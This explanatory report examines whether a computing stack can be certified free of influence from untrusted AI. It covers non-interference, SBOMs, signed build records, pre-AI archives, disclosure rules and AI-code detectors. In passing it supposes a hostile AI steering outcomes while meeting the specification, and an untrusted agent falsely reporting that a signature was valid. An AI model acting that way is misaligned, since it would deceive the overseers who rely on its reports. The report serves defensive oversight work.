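# Can a computing stack be certified free of influence from untrusted AI systems?

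## What a certificate would have to say

A computing stack is everything a computer depends on: the design of its chips, the firmware that starts them, the operating system, the compilers that produced its programs, the applications, and the documents people used to build and run all of these. A certificate would be a signed statement that no untrusted AI influenced a given stack. "Untrusted" means the certifier must assume the AI may be acting against the user's interests, even if no one has caught it doing so. An election office might want such a statement, and so might a laboratory that needs to supervise an AI system from computers the system cannot have tampered with. Some laws already require suppliers to make promises about the origin of their equipment. Whether anyone could truthfully sign a promise about AI depends first on what counts as "influence".

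### One program and what lies under it

A programmer writes a laptop's calculator program as source code, which is text that other programmers can read and change. The laptop's processor cannot run that text, so another program, the compiler, translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. Most users receive only the binary, and few people could work out from it what the program does.

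The calculator gets its keystrokes from the operating system, which also draws the result on the screen. The operating system relies on firmware, the software stored in the machine's chips. The firmware runs on circuits that engineers laid out with design software and a factory made. The calculator's programmer probably also used libraries, ready-made code by other people, for jobs such as handling long decimals. The programmer also worked from documents such as a standard for computer arithmetic, a language manual and a processor handbook.

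Real stacks are large. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured 48 open-source projects that together make up a working AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, excluding chip designs.

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what happened to it. For the calculator, this covers who wrote the source, which compiler translated it, and on which machine and when. An attestation is a signed statement, by a person or a machine, about how an item was made. The computer that compiled the calculator might sign a statement that it produced this binary from a particular version of the source. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. The trusted computing base is the set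 of parts that must be sound for a security claim to hold, so it depends on the claim. If the claim is that the calculator never sends the user's figures over the network, the base includes the operating system, firmware and processor, because any of them could send the figures without the calculator's help. If the claim is that the binary matches its source code, the base also includes the compiler.

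### Three ways into a calculator

Direct authorship means that an AI wrote code, a design or text in the stack. For example, the programmer asks an AI for the function behind the percent key and pastes in the answer. Acharya (2025), in *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices*, describes the result as code "whose true author is an AI (even if a human pressed enter)".

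An AI can influence a program through the tools used to build it, without writing any of its source code. If a programmer writes every line by hand but an AI wrote part of the compiler, the binary is partly the AI's work.

Indirect influence reaches a computing stack through a person, or another model, that has learned from an AI's output. For example, a programmer might ask a chatbot how calculators should round numbers, read the reply, and then write the rounding code without help. This kind of habit is now common. Acharya reports that developers learn an unfamiliar codebase by asking an assistant questions, where they once spent hours reading. Experiments on people have begun to measure how much such advice influences their work.

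In practice the borders are disputed. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a contribution of 8,770 added lines in 95 files as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had supplied only autocompletion, and the available evidence does not settle who was right. Even on the contributor's account, each accepted completion is a short piece of direct authorship by AI.

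### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the papers for its stock market listing, the first of which was its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) also reported, from the amended version, that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, according to a news report listed in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026).

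AI companies are an extreme case. The broadest figures come from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. Programmers there propose changes through "pull requests", which a project's maintainers accept or refuse. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests began with a draft by an AI agent, a program that carries out coding tasks with little supervision, up from 17% in March. These figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub's totals generally include private projects as well as public ones. For public projects alone, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a running tracker, found signs of agents' work in 32.5% of the pull requests it had sampled up to late September.

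Older and more heavily used projects show lower shares, and a stack depends mostly on those projects. AI World (2026) looked at a million repositories (stores of a project's code and history) of critical open-source software. The share of pull requests with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Horikawa and colleagues found an agent's signature on about 6% of the commits (individual recorded changes) made between June 2025 and August 2026 in 1,226 repositories more than five years old.

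That last figure is biased in both directions. The researchers sampled only projects that had already received at least one pull request from an agent, which raises the share. But signatures are optional and removable, so an unsigned commit may still be an AI's work, and the researchers treat their count as a lower bound. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, shows how much a count can miss. It found 28,154 commits when searching only for the account name of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 850,157 when also searching the text of commit messages.

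These figures all count direct authorship. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives one of the few broader estimates. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records and rated by Claude models, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, much of that work is choosing experiments and judging results, which a search for AI-written lines would not detect.

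### Non-interference

Computer security has had a strict definition of "no influence" since the early 1980s. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it as non-interference in *Security Policies and Security Models*, and its main use has been in military systems that hold material at several levels of secrecy. Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that one party is non-interfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

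Earlier definitions mostly concerned access control, meaning rules about who may read or write what. Rushby objected that a system could follow such rules to the letter and still be obviously insecure. The same objection applies to a rule that no AI may have write access to the calculator's source code, because a programmer could retype an AI's answer into the code without breaking the rule.

Rushby's formal version treats the system as a machine that starts in a state s₀ and receives a sequence of actions α, each belonging to some party. For any party v, purge(α, v) is the same sequence after deleting every action by parties that the policy forbids to influence v. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every final action a,

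output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

Here run gives the state the machine reaches, dom(a) is the party performing a, and output is what that party gets back. If two histories differ only in what the AI did, purging its actions turns both into the same sequence, so both must give the same output. The user would therefore see the same thing whatever the AI had done, even if it had done nothing.

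The calculator's programmer has to decide what the program shows when a user rounds 2.5 to a whole number. One common convention rounds halves up, which gives 3, and another rounds them to the nearest even number, which gives 2. The programmer asks an AI, which recommends the even rule, and then writes the code by hand. Without the AI's reply, the programmer would have rounded halves up, and the calculator would show 3 instead of 2. Removing the AI's one action changes the output, so non-interference fails, even though the AI wrote none of the code and its advice was reasonable.

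The equation may fail even if the programmer meant to use the even rule all along and the AI agreed. It has to hold for every sequence of actions, including every reply the AI could have given. If a well-argued case for rounding up would have changed the programmer's mind, the output depended on the AI. To rule this out, a certifier would need to know how the programmer would have reacted to replies the AI never gave, and no provenance record contains that.

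The example also depends on where the certifier draws the boundary of the system. Usually the system is a computer, and people outside it supply the inputs. With that boundary, the AI's reply seems to have no influence, because removing it while keeping the programmer's keystrokes the same produces an identical binary. The influence shows only if the programmer counts as part of the system. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean described a related difficulty inside computers. He found the treatment of causes in such definitions "very tricky" and concluded that programs themselves have to count as inputs to the system.

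Engineers can prove non-interference for a computer by using what Rushby calls an unwinding theorem, which replaces the claim about all possible histories with three checks on single steps. They first group the states that look alike to the user. Then they show that states in the same group give the user the same outputs, that any action taken in two states from the same group leads to states that also share a group, and that no action by the forbidden party changes how the state looks to the user. The proof requires a complete description of the machine's states and steps, and nobody has such a description for a programmer.

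### Weaker claims

Rushby was writing about a looser policy, which allows influence only through a named go-between. His standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The side that handles readable text must be able to affect the network side for messages to be sent, but it may do so only through the encryption unit and a bypass for address headers. If a human reviewer takes the place of the encryption unit, the policy becomes one that a software company might adopt, in which AI output may reach the calculator only through the reviewer. Rushby notes that what the go-betweens must do is a separate problem. A certifier could therefore confirm that every AI contribution went through review without knowing whether the reviewer understood any of it.

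Other claims drop the question of influence in part or altogether.

| Claim about the calculator | What the certifier needs | What may still be the case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference: it would be the same whatever the AI had done | Knowledge of how every person and tool would have acted otherwise | Human error or human sabotage |
| AI output reached it only through named reviewers | A complete record of every route in | A reviewer approved something harmful |
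| It has no AI-written lines | A reliable record of who wrote each line | An AI wrote part of the compiler, or advised the programmer |
| The binary matches reviewed source code | The source, the reviewers' findings and a sound comparison | An AI wrote the source, and the reviewers missed a flaw |
| Its behaviour meets a specification | A written specification, with tests or a proof | An AI wrote all of it, and some behaviour falls outside the specification |

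Claims lower in the table require the certifier to know less about the past, but a higher claim does not in general imply a lower one. A calculator can get its sums right or wrong whether it was written wholly by people or wholly by an AI. Also, not every claim can be made about every part of a stack. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can yet retrain an AI model and get the same file bit for bit. If the calculator included a small model for reading handwriting, a matching checksum would therefore not show that the model came from the training procedure its maker describes.

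Most buyers would presumably settle for "no harmful influence", which is a different kind of claim from "no influence". *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, an introduction to the field, distinguishes safety properties, which say that a system will never do some particular undesirable thing, from security properties, which nobody can define by forbidding certain behaviours. "The calculator never shows a wrong sum" is a safety property, and one wrong sum would disprove it. No single run could disprove "the AI had no influence on the rounding", because 2 is an acceptable answer with or without that influence. The certifier would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI.

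A claim of no harmful influence avoids that problem, but someone has to write down beforehand what counts as harm. If the specification asks only for rounding to the nearest whole number, rounding halves up and rounding them to the nearest even number both pass. But if a billing department puts a million invoices through the calculator, rounding every half up steadily moves money from customers to the company, while rounding to even largely avoids this. An AI could deliberately produce either outcome without violating the specification. Whoever writes the specification can close this gap by naming the rounding rule, provided they have thought of it.

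## Component lists, signed build records and dated archives

A certifier needs records from the time a stack was made to sign any claim about how it was made. The software industry already keeps such records, mainly to find known flaws in its products and detect tampering by human attackers.

### What a component list holds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone reports a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to find which of its products contain that library. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The CycloneDX documentation has a sample entry for a web-server library called tomcat-catalina, from a fictitious company. The table below expands that sample to cover the eight facts now recommended for each component in US guidance.

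| Field | Sample entry | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Acme | Contact someone about a flaw |
| Name | tomcat-catalina | Recognise the library |
| Version | 9.0.14 | Tell whether a flaw in certain versions applies |
| Identifiers | pkg:maven/com.acme/tomcat-catalina@9.0.14 | Look the library up in databases of known flaws |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 | Check the terms of use |
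| Hash value | 3942447fac867ae5cdb3229b658f4d48 | Check that a file is the one on the list |
| Hash algorithm | MD5 | Repeat the calculation |
| Dependency relationship | The application includes this library | Work out which products a flaw affects |

A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, so anyone who repeats the calculation can check whether they have the same file. The sample is old, and its hash has the length of an MD5 hash. Researchers can now construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a current SBOM should use a stronger algorithm.

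The calculator's SBOM would have an entry like this for its decimal library and another for anything that library depends on. None of the eight facts is about how the library was written.

### The official minimum

The formats require very little. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only two top-level fields, the format's name and the specification version, so a valid file can be nearly empty. Governments have therefore drawn up lists of what an SBOM should contain.

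The US Department of Commerce published the first such list in 2021. It had seven data fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other identifiers, its dependency relationships, the author of the SBOM and a timestamp. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft revision in August 2025 and, with 17 partner agencies, the final text on 29 July 2026. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) creates no legal duty. It has 17 fields, ten of them new. Three of the new fields describe the component: its licence, its hash and the hash algorithm. The other seven describe the SBOM itself, including the author's digital signature, the tool that generated the SBOM, and whether the author generated it before, during or after the build.

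Under the 2021 list, an SBOM needed to include only top-level dependencies, the components that a program uses directly. The 2026 text extends this to all components, including the dependencies of dependencies. The stated reason is that if a flawed library is missing from the SBOM, the recipient should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. This matters for certification because an SBOM that meets this standard supports a negative claim, such as "this calculator doesn't contain that library".

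The calculator's SBOM can't support the claim that the calculator contains no AI-written code, because none of the 17 fields covers AI authorship. The producer field names the same organisation whether its staff or an AI wrote the component. The tool field names the program that generated the SBOM. If a developer pastes working code from another project, CISA's guidance lets the SBOM's author list that code as a dependency, which makes flaws easier to trace. The guidance has no equivalent provision for code pasted from a chatbot.

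An SBOM can also omit the compiler and files that aren't code, including most manuals and standards. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. The calculator needs its compiler only during the build, so the minimum doesn't clearly cover the compiler, although both common formats have optional ways to record build tools.

An author's signature on an SBOM shows that nobody has altered the list since it was signed, but not that the list is true. CISA places accuracy, coverage and completeness outside the scope of its minimum, and suggests that recipients use binary analysis tools to look for unlisted components. Authors should at least mark each gap and say whether they don't know the information or are withholding it.

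### The European requirement

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of most products with digital elements to produce an SBOM. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide that reproduces the law's text, the SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirms.

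This minimum covers fewer levels of dependencies than CISA's. In the open-source AI stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, direct dependencies made up at most about two-fifths of all packages. The calculator's manufacturer could satisfy the clause by listing the decimal library and omitting everything it relies on.

CRA Guide's *Software Bill of Materials* quotes a clause that lets the manufacturer decide whether to make the SBOM available to users, so the public may never see it. The SBOM must still be part of the product's technical documentation, and national authorities can act if that documentation is missing or incomplete. They can also carry out coordinated "sweeps" of a product category, which may include buying products under a cover identity. Such checks would give a European SBOM more backing than a supplier's word alone, but the clause covers components, not who or what wrote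 them.

### AI bills of materials

Several bodies have extended SBOMs to AI systems. The most official extension is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries published jointly. It adds to the minimum elements for SBOMs in general and, like them, is voluntary. Its elements fall into seven clusters: the SBOM's metadata, the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

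If the calculator had a small model for reading handwriting, the G7 list would include the model's producer, version and hash, how its makers trained it, and where their data came from. Two elements bear on AI influence. A model's description should include its lineage, such as any earlier model whose outputs its makers used to train it. The provenance of synthetic data (data that a program generated) should include the method of generation. A list filled in honestly would therefore show that one AI had shaped another, which is a form of indirect influence. But these elements apply only to models and datasets, so if an AI had written the calculator's ordinary code, the list would have no place to record it.

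The extensions to the file formats also focus on AI components. SPDX 3.0 added a profile for describing them, and CycloneDX reserves names for the properties of models, prompts and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into pieces for a model). Recording an AI's contributions to ordinary software requires going beyond these extensions. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes a CycloneDX extension that would trace "agentic AI contributions", but it is research and not part of the standard.

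Even for models, the lists are only as accurate as the documents behind them. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) explain in *ES-Trace* that existing generators mostly copy from the model card, the short description that a developer publishes with a model. One generator found the technical paper for the language model OLMo 2 but still reported the model's energy use as missing, although the paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours. In their audit of 26 code-writing models, they also found papers and other documents that described a different version from the one under examination. A field in an AI bill of materials may therefore be empty even though the information has been published, or may be filled in with details of a different version of the model.

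### A build record, step by step

Component lists describe what is in a product. To show how a binary came from its source, a project needs signed records of the steps in between. Suppose releasing the calculator takes three steps: the programmer approves a version of the source, a build service compiles it, and a colleague packs the binary into an installer.

With in-toto, an open framework for such records, the project's owner first signs a plan that lists the three steps, whose cryptographic key may sign for each, and which outputs of one step must reappear as inputs to the next. At each step, in-toto's software calculates hashes of the input and output files, and the person or machine responsible signs them. Before installing the calculator, a user can check the signatures against the plan and compare the hashes. If someone swapped the binary on its way from the build service to the packer,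 the hash of the build service's output would differ from the hash of the packer's input.

A successful check proves that whoever held the right keys signed a connected set of records for these exact files. The user still has to trust that nobody stole a key, that the plan included every step that mattered, and that each signer reported the truth. An intruder who controls the build machine can sign accurate hashes of clean source and of a corrupted binary, and nothing in the record will look wrong.

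The build record also can't show whether an AI wrote the source code, because it begins with the finished source file. If the programmer copied the percent-key function from a chatbot, the record doesn't show that, and every signature is still valid.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build records by how hard they are to fake. A SLSA build record usually uses the in-toto format. It lists the binary's hash, the identity of the build service, the source version and settings, and other files that went into the build. Version 1.2 also grades how a project manages its source code.

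| Level | What it requires | What the user still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of the build exists | Nearly everything, since the record may be unsigned |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | The service, and anyone able to interfere with it during a build |
| Build 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of their reach | The service's operator, software and hardware |
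| Source 1 | The project keeps its code under version control | The history, which the project may be able to rewrite |
| Source 2 | The hosting service preserves the history and issues a record for each revision | The hosting service and the account holders |
| Source 3 | The hosting service continuously enforces the project's stated rules | The quality of those rules |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to each change | Their understanding of the change, and where its text came from |

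Even a Build 3 record can fail to show the influence of tools. The specification requires only a best effort at listing the files that a build used, so the record may omit the compiler. If the compiler is listed, the entry identifies it but doesn't show who or what wrote it. A Source 4 grade comes close to showing that changes reached the calculator only through named reviewers. But it covers only the calculator's own code, so each library, compiler and operating system underneath would need its own grade.

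Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA don't fit AI models at all, because neither framework can represent the kind of ancestry a model can have. A model may descend from several others, the training may give a different result each time, and the organisations involved may not share records.

### The public log

A signature is useful only if the user knows whose key made it. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties keys to accounts that people already have. The calculator's programmer logs in with, say, a GitHub account. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new key to that account, and the programmer signs the release with the key. Sigstore then enters the signature in a public log called Rekor, whose structure lets outsiders tell if anyone later changes or removes an entry.

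A Sigstore signature proves that someone in control of the account signed the file at about the recorded time. Relying on it means trusting the login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and the security of the account. In September 2025, CISA reported a widespread compromise of npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, which spread through maintainers' accounts and automation (Shan 2026, *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*). An intruder with a maintainer's login can sign as the maintainer, and so can an AI agent that the maintainer has given access.

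A log could also record AI contributions as they happen. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) describes a small prototype that stores each prompt to a coding assistant with the resulting edit, and writes a hash of the pair to a public blockchain. Outsiders can check that the content existed by a certain time, in what order the entries came, and which key was used to submit them. They can't check whether the content is true, because the operator can invent a prompt or an edit before submitting it. Santos tested the prototype with only 14 entries on a test network, but this limit doesn't depend on scale, and it also applies to Rekor.

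Omissions are a bigger problem for a certifier. A log entry for the percent-key function is decent evidence that an AI wrote it, but a missing entry could mean either that the programmer used no AI or that they left the entry out. Labels and detectors for AI-written code are meant to show this from the code itself, but they have their own difficulties.

### How many projects have records, and who reads them

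All of this assumes that the records exist. For an earlier audit, Shan checked 30 supercomputing and quantum computing projects by hand. Two published signed releases, one had a build attestation and none had an SBOM. The sample is small and comes from research software, where maintainers often have little time for release work, so the results shouldn't be generalized to commercial products. Simpler records were unreliable too. Across 117 projects, the citation details that a project published in different places disagreed in 83.9% of the cases that Shan could cross-check.

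Shan then tested whether AI coding assistants look at such records before installing software, and registered the plan before running the experiment. The test used nine versions of each of six real projects. One version was unmodified. Five others had an SBOM, a signed release, a build attestation, a statement of the project's official channels, or all four. Two had a signature or attestation from the wrong identity, as might happen after a hijacking. The last reproduced contradictions in the project's own metadata. Three AI models each tried to install every version several times, both with and without an approval step before each command. Shan scored the models' actions from the computers' logs and ignored the models' own accounts of what they had done.

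In 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%), the assistant opened one of the records before installing. It never ran a command to verify one. Adding records to a project made no measurable difference, and the assistant paid no more attention to forged records than to valid ones. The approval step didn't help. There was no sign in a smaller set of 216 trials that more capable models solve the problem. The most capable one cost $1.00 per trial and verified nothing, while the model that most often opened a record cost $0.10.

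Most of the nine positive trials involved a single project, so even 0.5% may be too high for software in general. However, the assistants were given a copy of the project and told to install it, which gave them less reason to be suspicious than a download from an unknown site might. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the verification automatically.

The result means that an agent may add components to a stack without anyone having checked where they came from. A certifier can check existing records afterwards. But if the agent is untrusted, the certifier can't rely on its report that a signature was valid, and someone has to repeat the check on a computer the agent doesn't control.

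### Copies from before capable models

A certifier can avoid most questions about AI authorship by using software that is older than the AI. Suppose a trustworthy record from January 2020 contains the hash of the calculator's source code. If the hash algorithm is sound, nobody can write a new file to match an old hash, so the source already existed by then. This rules out AI authorship if no AI at that time could have written the source.

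The argument also covers indirect influence, since no programmer could have taken advice from a model that did not yet exist. The file's contents meet even the strict definition of non-interference because they would be the same whatever an AI did later, which no SBOM or signed build record guarantees.

Archived copies of software exist from before AI coding assistants were widely used. GitHub's Copilot, the first widely used assistant, appeared in preview in June 2021. Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a complete free operating system, has an archive of dated packages going back to 2005. In February 2020 GitHub copied the active public repositories on its site, and it later stored the copies on film in a former coal mine in Svalbard.

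Version-control systems record when a programmer made each change, but the date comes from the programmer's own computer, which can supply a false one. An archive held by someone else or a public timestamp is better evidence. The OpenTimestamps service has been anchoring hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain since 2016, according to Santos. Backdating one of these timestamps would require rewriting Bitcoin's history. For timestamps alone, Santos recommends OpenTimestamps or Rekor over the blockchain prototype.

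It is harder to say when AI became capable. Companies were already selling code-completion tools based on language models in 2019, though these could do far less than current ones. A laboratory may also have a model for some time before the public hears of it. A certifier can choose an earlier cut-off to be safe, but then has to accept older software.

An archive date covers only the archived copy. If someone compiles the 2020 source with a 2026 compiler, an AI may have influenced the new binary through the compiler. Using a binary from 2020 avoids this, but it still needs a processor and firmware to run, and a present-day computer probably read it from the archive. The date also gives no protection against flaws or sabotage by people. An AI can also influence the stack without writing any of it, by recommending which of several old versions to use.

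### The price of freezing software

Software frozen in 2020 keeps all its security flaws, including those discovered since. AI now finds many of these flaws. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had discovered a memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. The flaw affected all versions before 3.50.2, released that year. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, fixed twelve flaws, all of which the company AISLE had found with its AI system. Attackers can also use published fixes to find flaws in copies that nobody has updated.

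A certifier who accepts a fix written by an AI allows direct AI authorship again. If a person writes the fix by hand, the program contains none of the AI's text, but the AI still influences it, because its report led the person to change that line at that time. The repaired program therefore fails the strict definition. It could satisfy a weaker claim, such as "no AI-written lines", and a reviewer would have only a short change to read. Programmers call it backporting when they apply a single repair to an old version without the new version's other changes. Both CycloneDX and SPDX can record the repaired version as a descendant of the original, and the G7 guidelines explicitly call for this.

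Keeping the frozen system off any network reduces the danger, since attackers can exploit many flaws only if they can send the machine data. A laboratory that uses a few isolated computers to supervise an AI might accept the remaining risk, although those computers still have to receive the AI's output. An election office would find the risk harder to accept because it exchanges files with hundreds of polling stations.

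The Cyber Resilience Act requires European manufacturers to produce an SBOM and to deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk. Once the main obligations apply, a company that sells voting equipment with software from 2020 will have to keep repairing that software, and the election office will need a provenance record for every repair.

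## Tracing code to the AI model that wrote it

A signed build record begins with a finished source file, so it does not show whether an AI wrote that file, or which AI. A certifier can look for evidence of this in the programmer's declarations, the coding tool's logs, or the code itself.

### Declarations by programmers

In April 2026, with version 7.0, developers of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones) began asking contributors to declare AI help. They had agreed on the outline of the policy in late 2025, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). A person must take responsibility for every patch (a proposed change to the code), purely machine-generated patches are unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who wrote the rule, did not commit to enforcing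 it.

Contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" line to the description of each change, giving the AI agent's name and the model's version, according to wording that Van Assche (2026) quoted on the kernel's mailing list. Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons on the same list for naming the model. Maintainers could find the changes made with a model's help if a copyright ruling went against it, or if it proved prone to a particular kind of security flaw. The second reason is close to a certifier's own, because the label would also help to find a model's code if the model later turned out to be hostile.

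The kernel project gave up that benefit about three months later, when it changed the label to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, had objected that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information.

Even the shorter label didn't work well. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, carried the label. Developers believe that actual AI use is much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately left the label out. One developer on the mailing list pointed out that a contributor can deny having used AI and nobody can prove otherwise, even when the patch looks obviously machine-written. Another asked how much AI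 help should require the label, since an AI may write a whole patch in one go or write one that a developer then reviews carefully.

By mid-October 2026 several prominent maintainers supported Levin's new proposal to drop the requirement, but the proposal hadn't yet been merged into the kernel. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. They suggested putting this in the cover letter, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). A cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, doesn't normally become part of the code's permanent history. If the proposal were merged, a certifier with only the source code and its history would find no declaration and would have to search the mailing-list archives.

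Other projects have chosen bans. Gentoo, a version of Linux that users compile themselves, forbade AI-assisted contributions in April 2024. NetBSD, another free operating system, followed in May 2024. It presumes AI-generated code to be "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before such code is added. QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, announced in June 2025 that it would decline any contribution believed to contain AI output. Its main concern was that contributors must confirm they have the right to submit their code, and the copyright status of AI output was unclear. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, rejects such bans and argues that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use.

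A ban probably discourages some honest contributors from using AI, but the maintainers who enforce it have the same evidence as the kernel's maintainers. When a patch arrives without a label, they have to take the contributor's word that no AI was used. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which few developers explicitly credited AI tools, especially after editing the output. Declarations are therefore probably least complete for code that a person and an AI wrote together.

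### Logs that tie lines to prompts

A log made by the coding tool doesn't depend on the programmer's memory. Tracybot, an open-source tool, links a programmer's conversation with a coding agent to the lines of code it produced. Suppose the calculator's programmer asks an agent for the percent-key function. Tracybot saves a snapshot of the files just before and just after the agent edits them, so the difference is the agent's work. It then collects the prompts that led to the change. The last prompt is often too short to explain the change ("go with the first option"), so for some agents Tracybot adds up to five earlier prompts from the same session that changed no files. When the programmer commits the code, Tracybot attaches this record to the commit. A colleague can later click on a line and read the conversation behind it.

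When a programmer edits a line the agent wrote, Tracybot compares the old and new text with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, Tracybot still attributes the line to the agent, since a change as small as renaming a variable should not change the author. Otherwise it attributes the line to the programmer. A programmer who heavily rewrites the percent-key function would therefore become its author, even if the method still came from the AI. Participants in the tool's evaluation found this choice between two authors too simple and asked for a layered view.

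The larger problem for a certifier is that Tracybot works with only three agents and one editor, and attributes all other code to a human. If the programmer copies the function from a chatbot in a web browser, the log shows it as human-written. A certifier would need the log to have a third label for lines of unknown origin.

Albu and colleagues tested how sensible the labels seem to people by showing 24 participants screenshots of five situations. Most participants had two years or less of professional experience. In four of the five situations, more than 83% agreed with the attribution. None of the participants used the tool, so the study didn't measure how often the labels are wrong in real work.

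A log also needs protection from the people and programs it describes. Santos's blockchain prototype makes later changes to a log detectable, but Santos notes that false entries would require other controls, such as signed capture at the source. The company that runs the model could sign each prompt and reply as they happen. The certifier would then depend on that company's honesty, and code from any other model would still be missing from the log.

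### Detectors

A detector needs only the code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built one that looks for files in which an AI wrote or substantially changed any part. They started from a small language model for code and made two versions of it, one trained further on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. Each version estimates how likely the next token is, a token being a word or piece of a word. For the token x at position t, the detector calculates

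s = log p_AI(x) − log p_human(x)

where both probabilities depend on the code before x. A positive s means that the token was more likely according to the version trained on AI code. The subtraction matters because some tokens, such as a closing bracket, are easy to predict whoever wrote them. When the researchers used only the AI-trained version's probabilities, the detector did little better than chance.

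In its simplest form, the detector averages s over the file and flags the file if the average exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of human-written files would trigger a false alarm. At that rate, the best version, which also examines blocks of 8 or 16 lines, found 48.4% of the AI-involved files, averaged over six kinds of test. Six older statistical methods each found less than 1%, no better than flagging files at random. The new detector did as well on code from four models absent from its training data as on code from models included in it.

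The detector did worse on files that combined human and AI code. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI-involved file a higher score than a random human one, was 0.749 on these files and 0.853 over all the tests, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On an outside collection of mixed files, in which a typical AI-written stretch was two lines long, the best-performing version found 19.1% of the files at a 1% false-alarm rate.

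Ordinary editing also weakens detection. Removing the comments, which are notes for human readers that have no effect on the program, lowered the simplest version's detection rate from 47.1% to 21.4%. Its AUROC fell by only about 0.035, and standardising the code's layout lowered it by about the same amount.

The detector rarely raised false alarms on whole files of real code. Xu and colleagues tested it on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when AI coding assistants were still uncommon, and it flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them, depending on the version. The rate varied by programming language, and for the worst language it was about ten times the overall rate. The detector was much less reliable on individual lines, where it raised false alarms on 17.3%. The researchers describe their main results as an upper bound on what a user should expect in practice.

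### What a flag is worth

Suppose a certifier runs the best version of this detector on 10,000 files, of which 1,000 contain AI-written code. At a detection rate of 48.4%, it flags 484 of those and misses 516. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human-written files. Of the 574 flagged files, 484 (84%) contain AI code, as do 516 of the 9,426 files that pass. A pass therefore reduces the chance that a file contains AI code by only about half, from 10% to 5.5%.

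The result depends heavily on how common AI code is to begin with:

| Files with AI code, out of 10,000 | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged files with AI code | Missed | Share of passed files with AI code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 99 | 33% | 52 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 484 | 90 | 84% | 516 | 5.5% |
| 4,000 | 1,936 | 60 | 97% | 2,064 | 26% |

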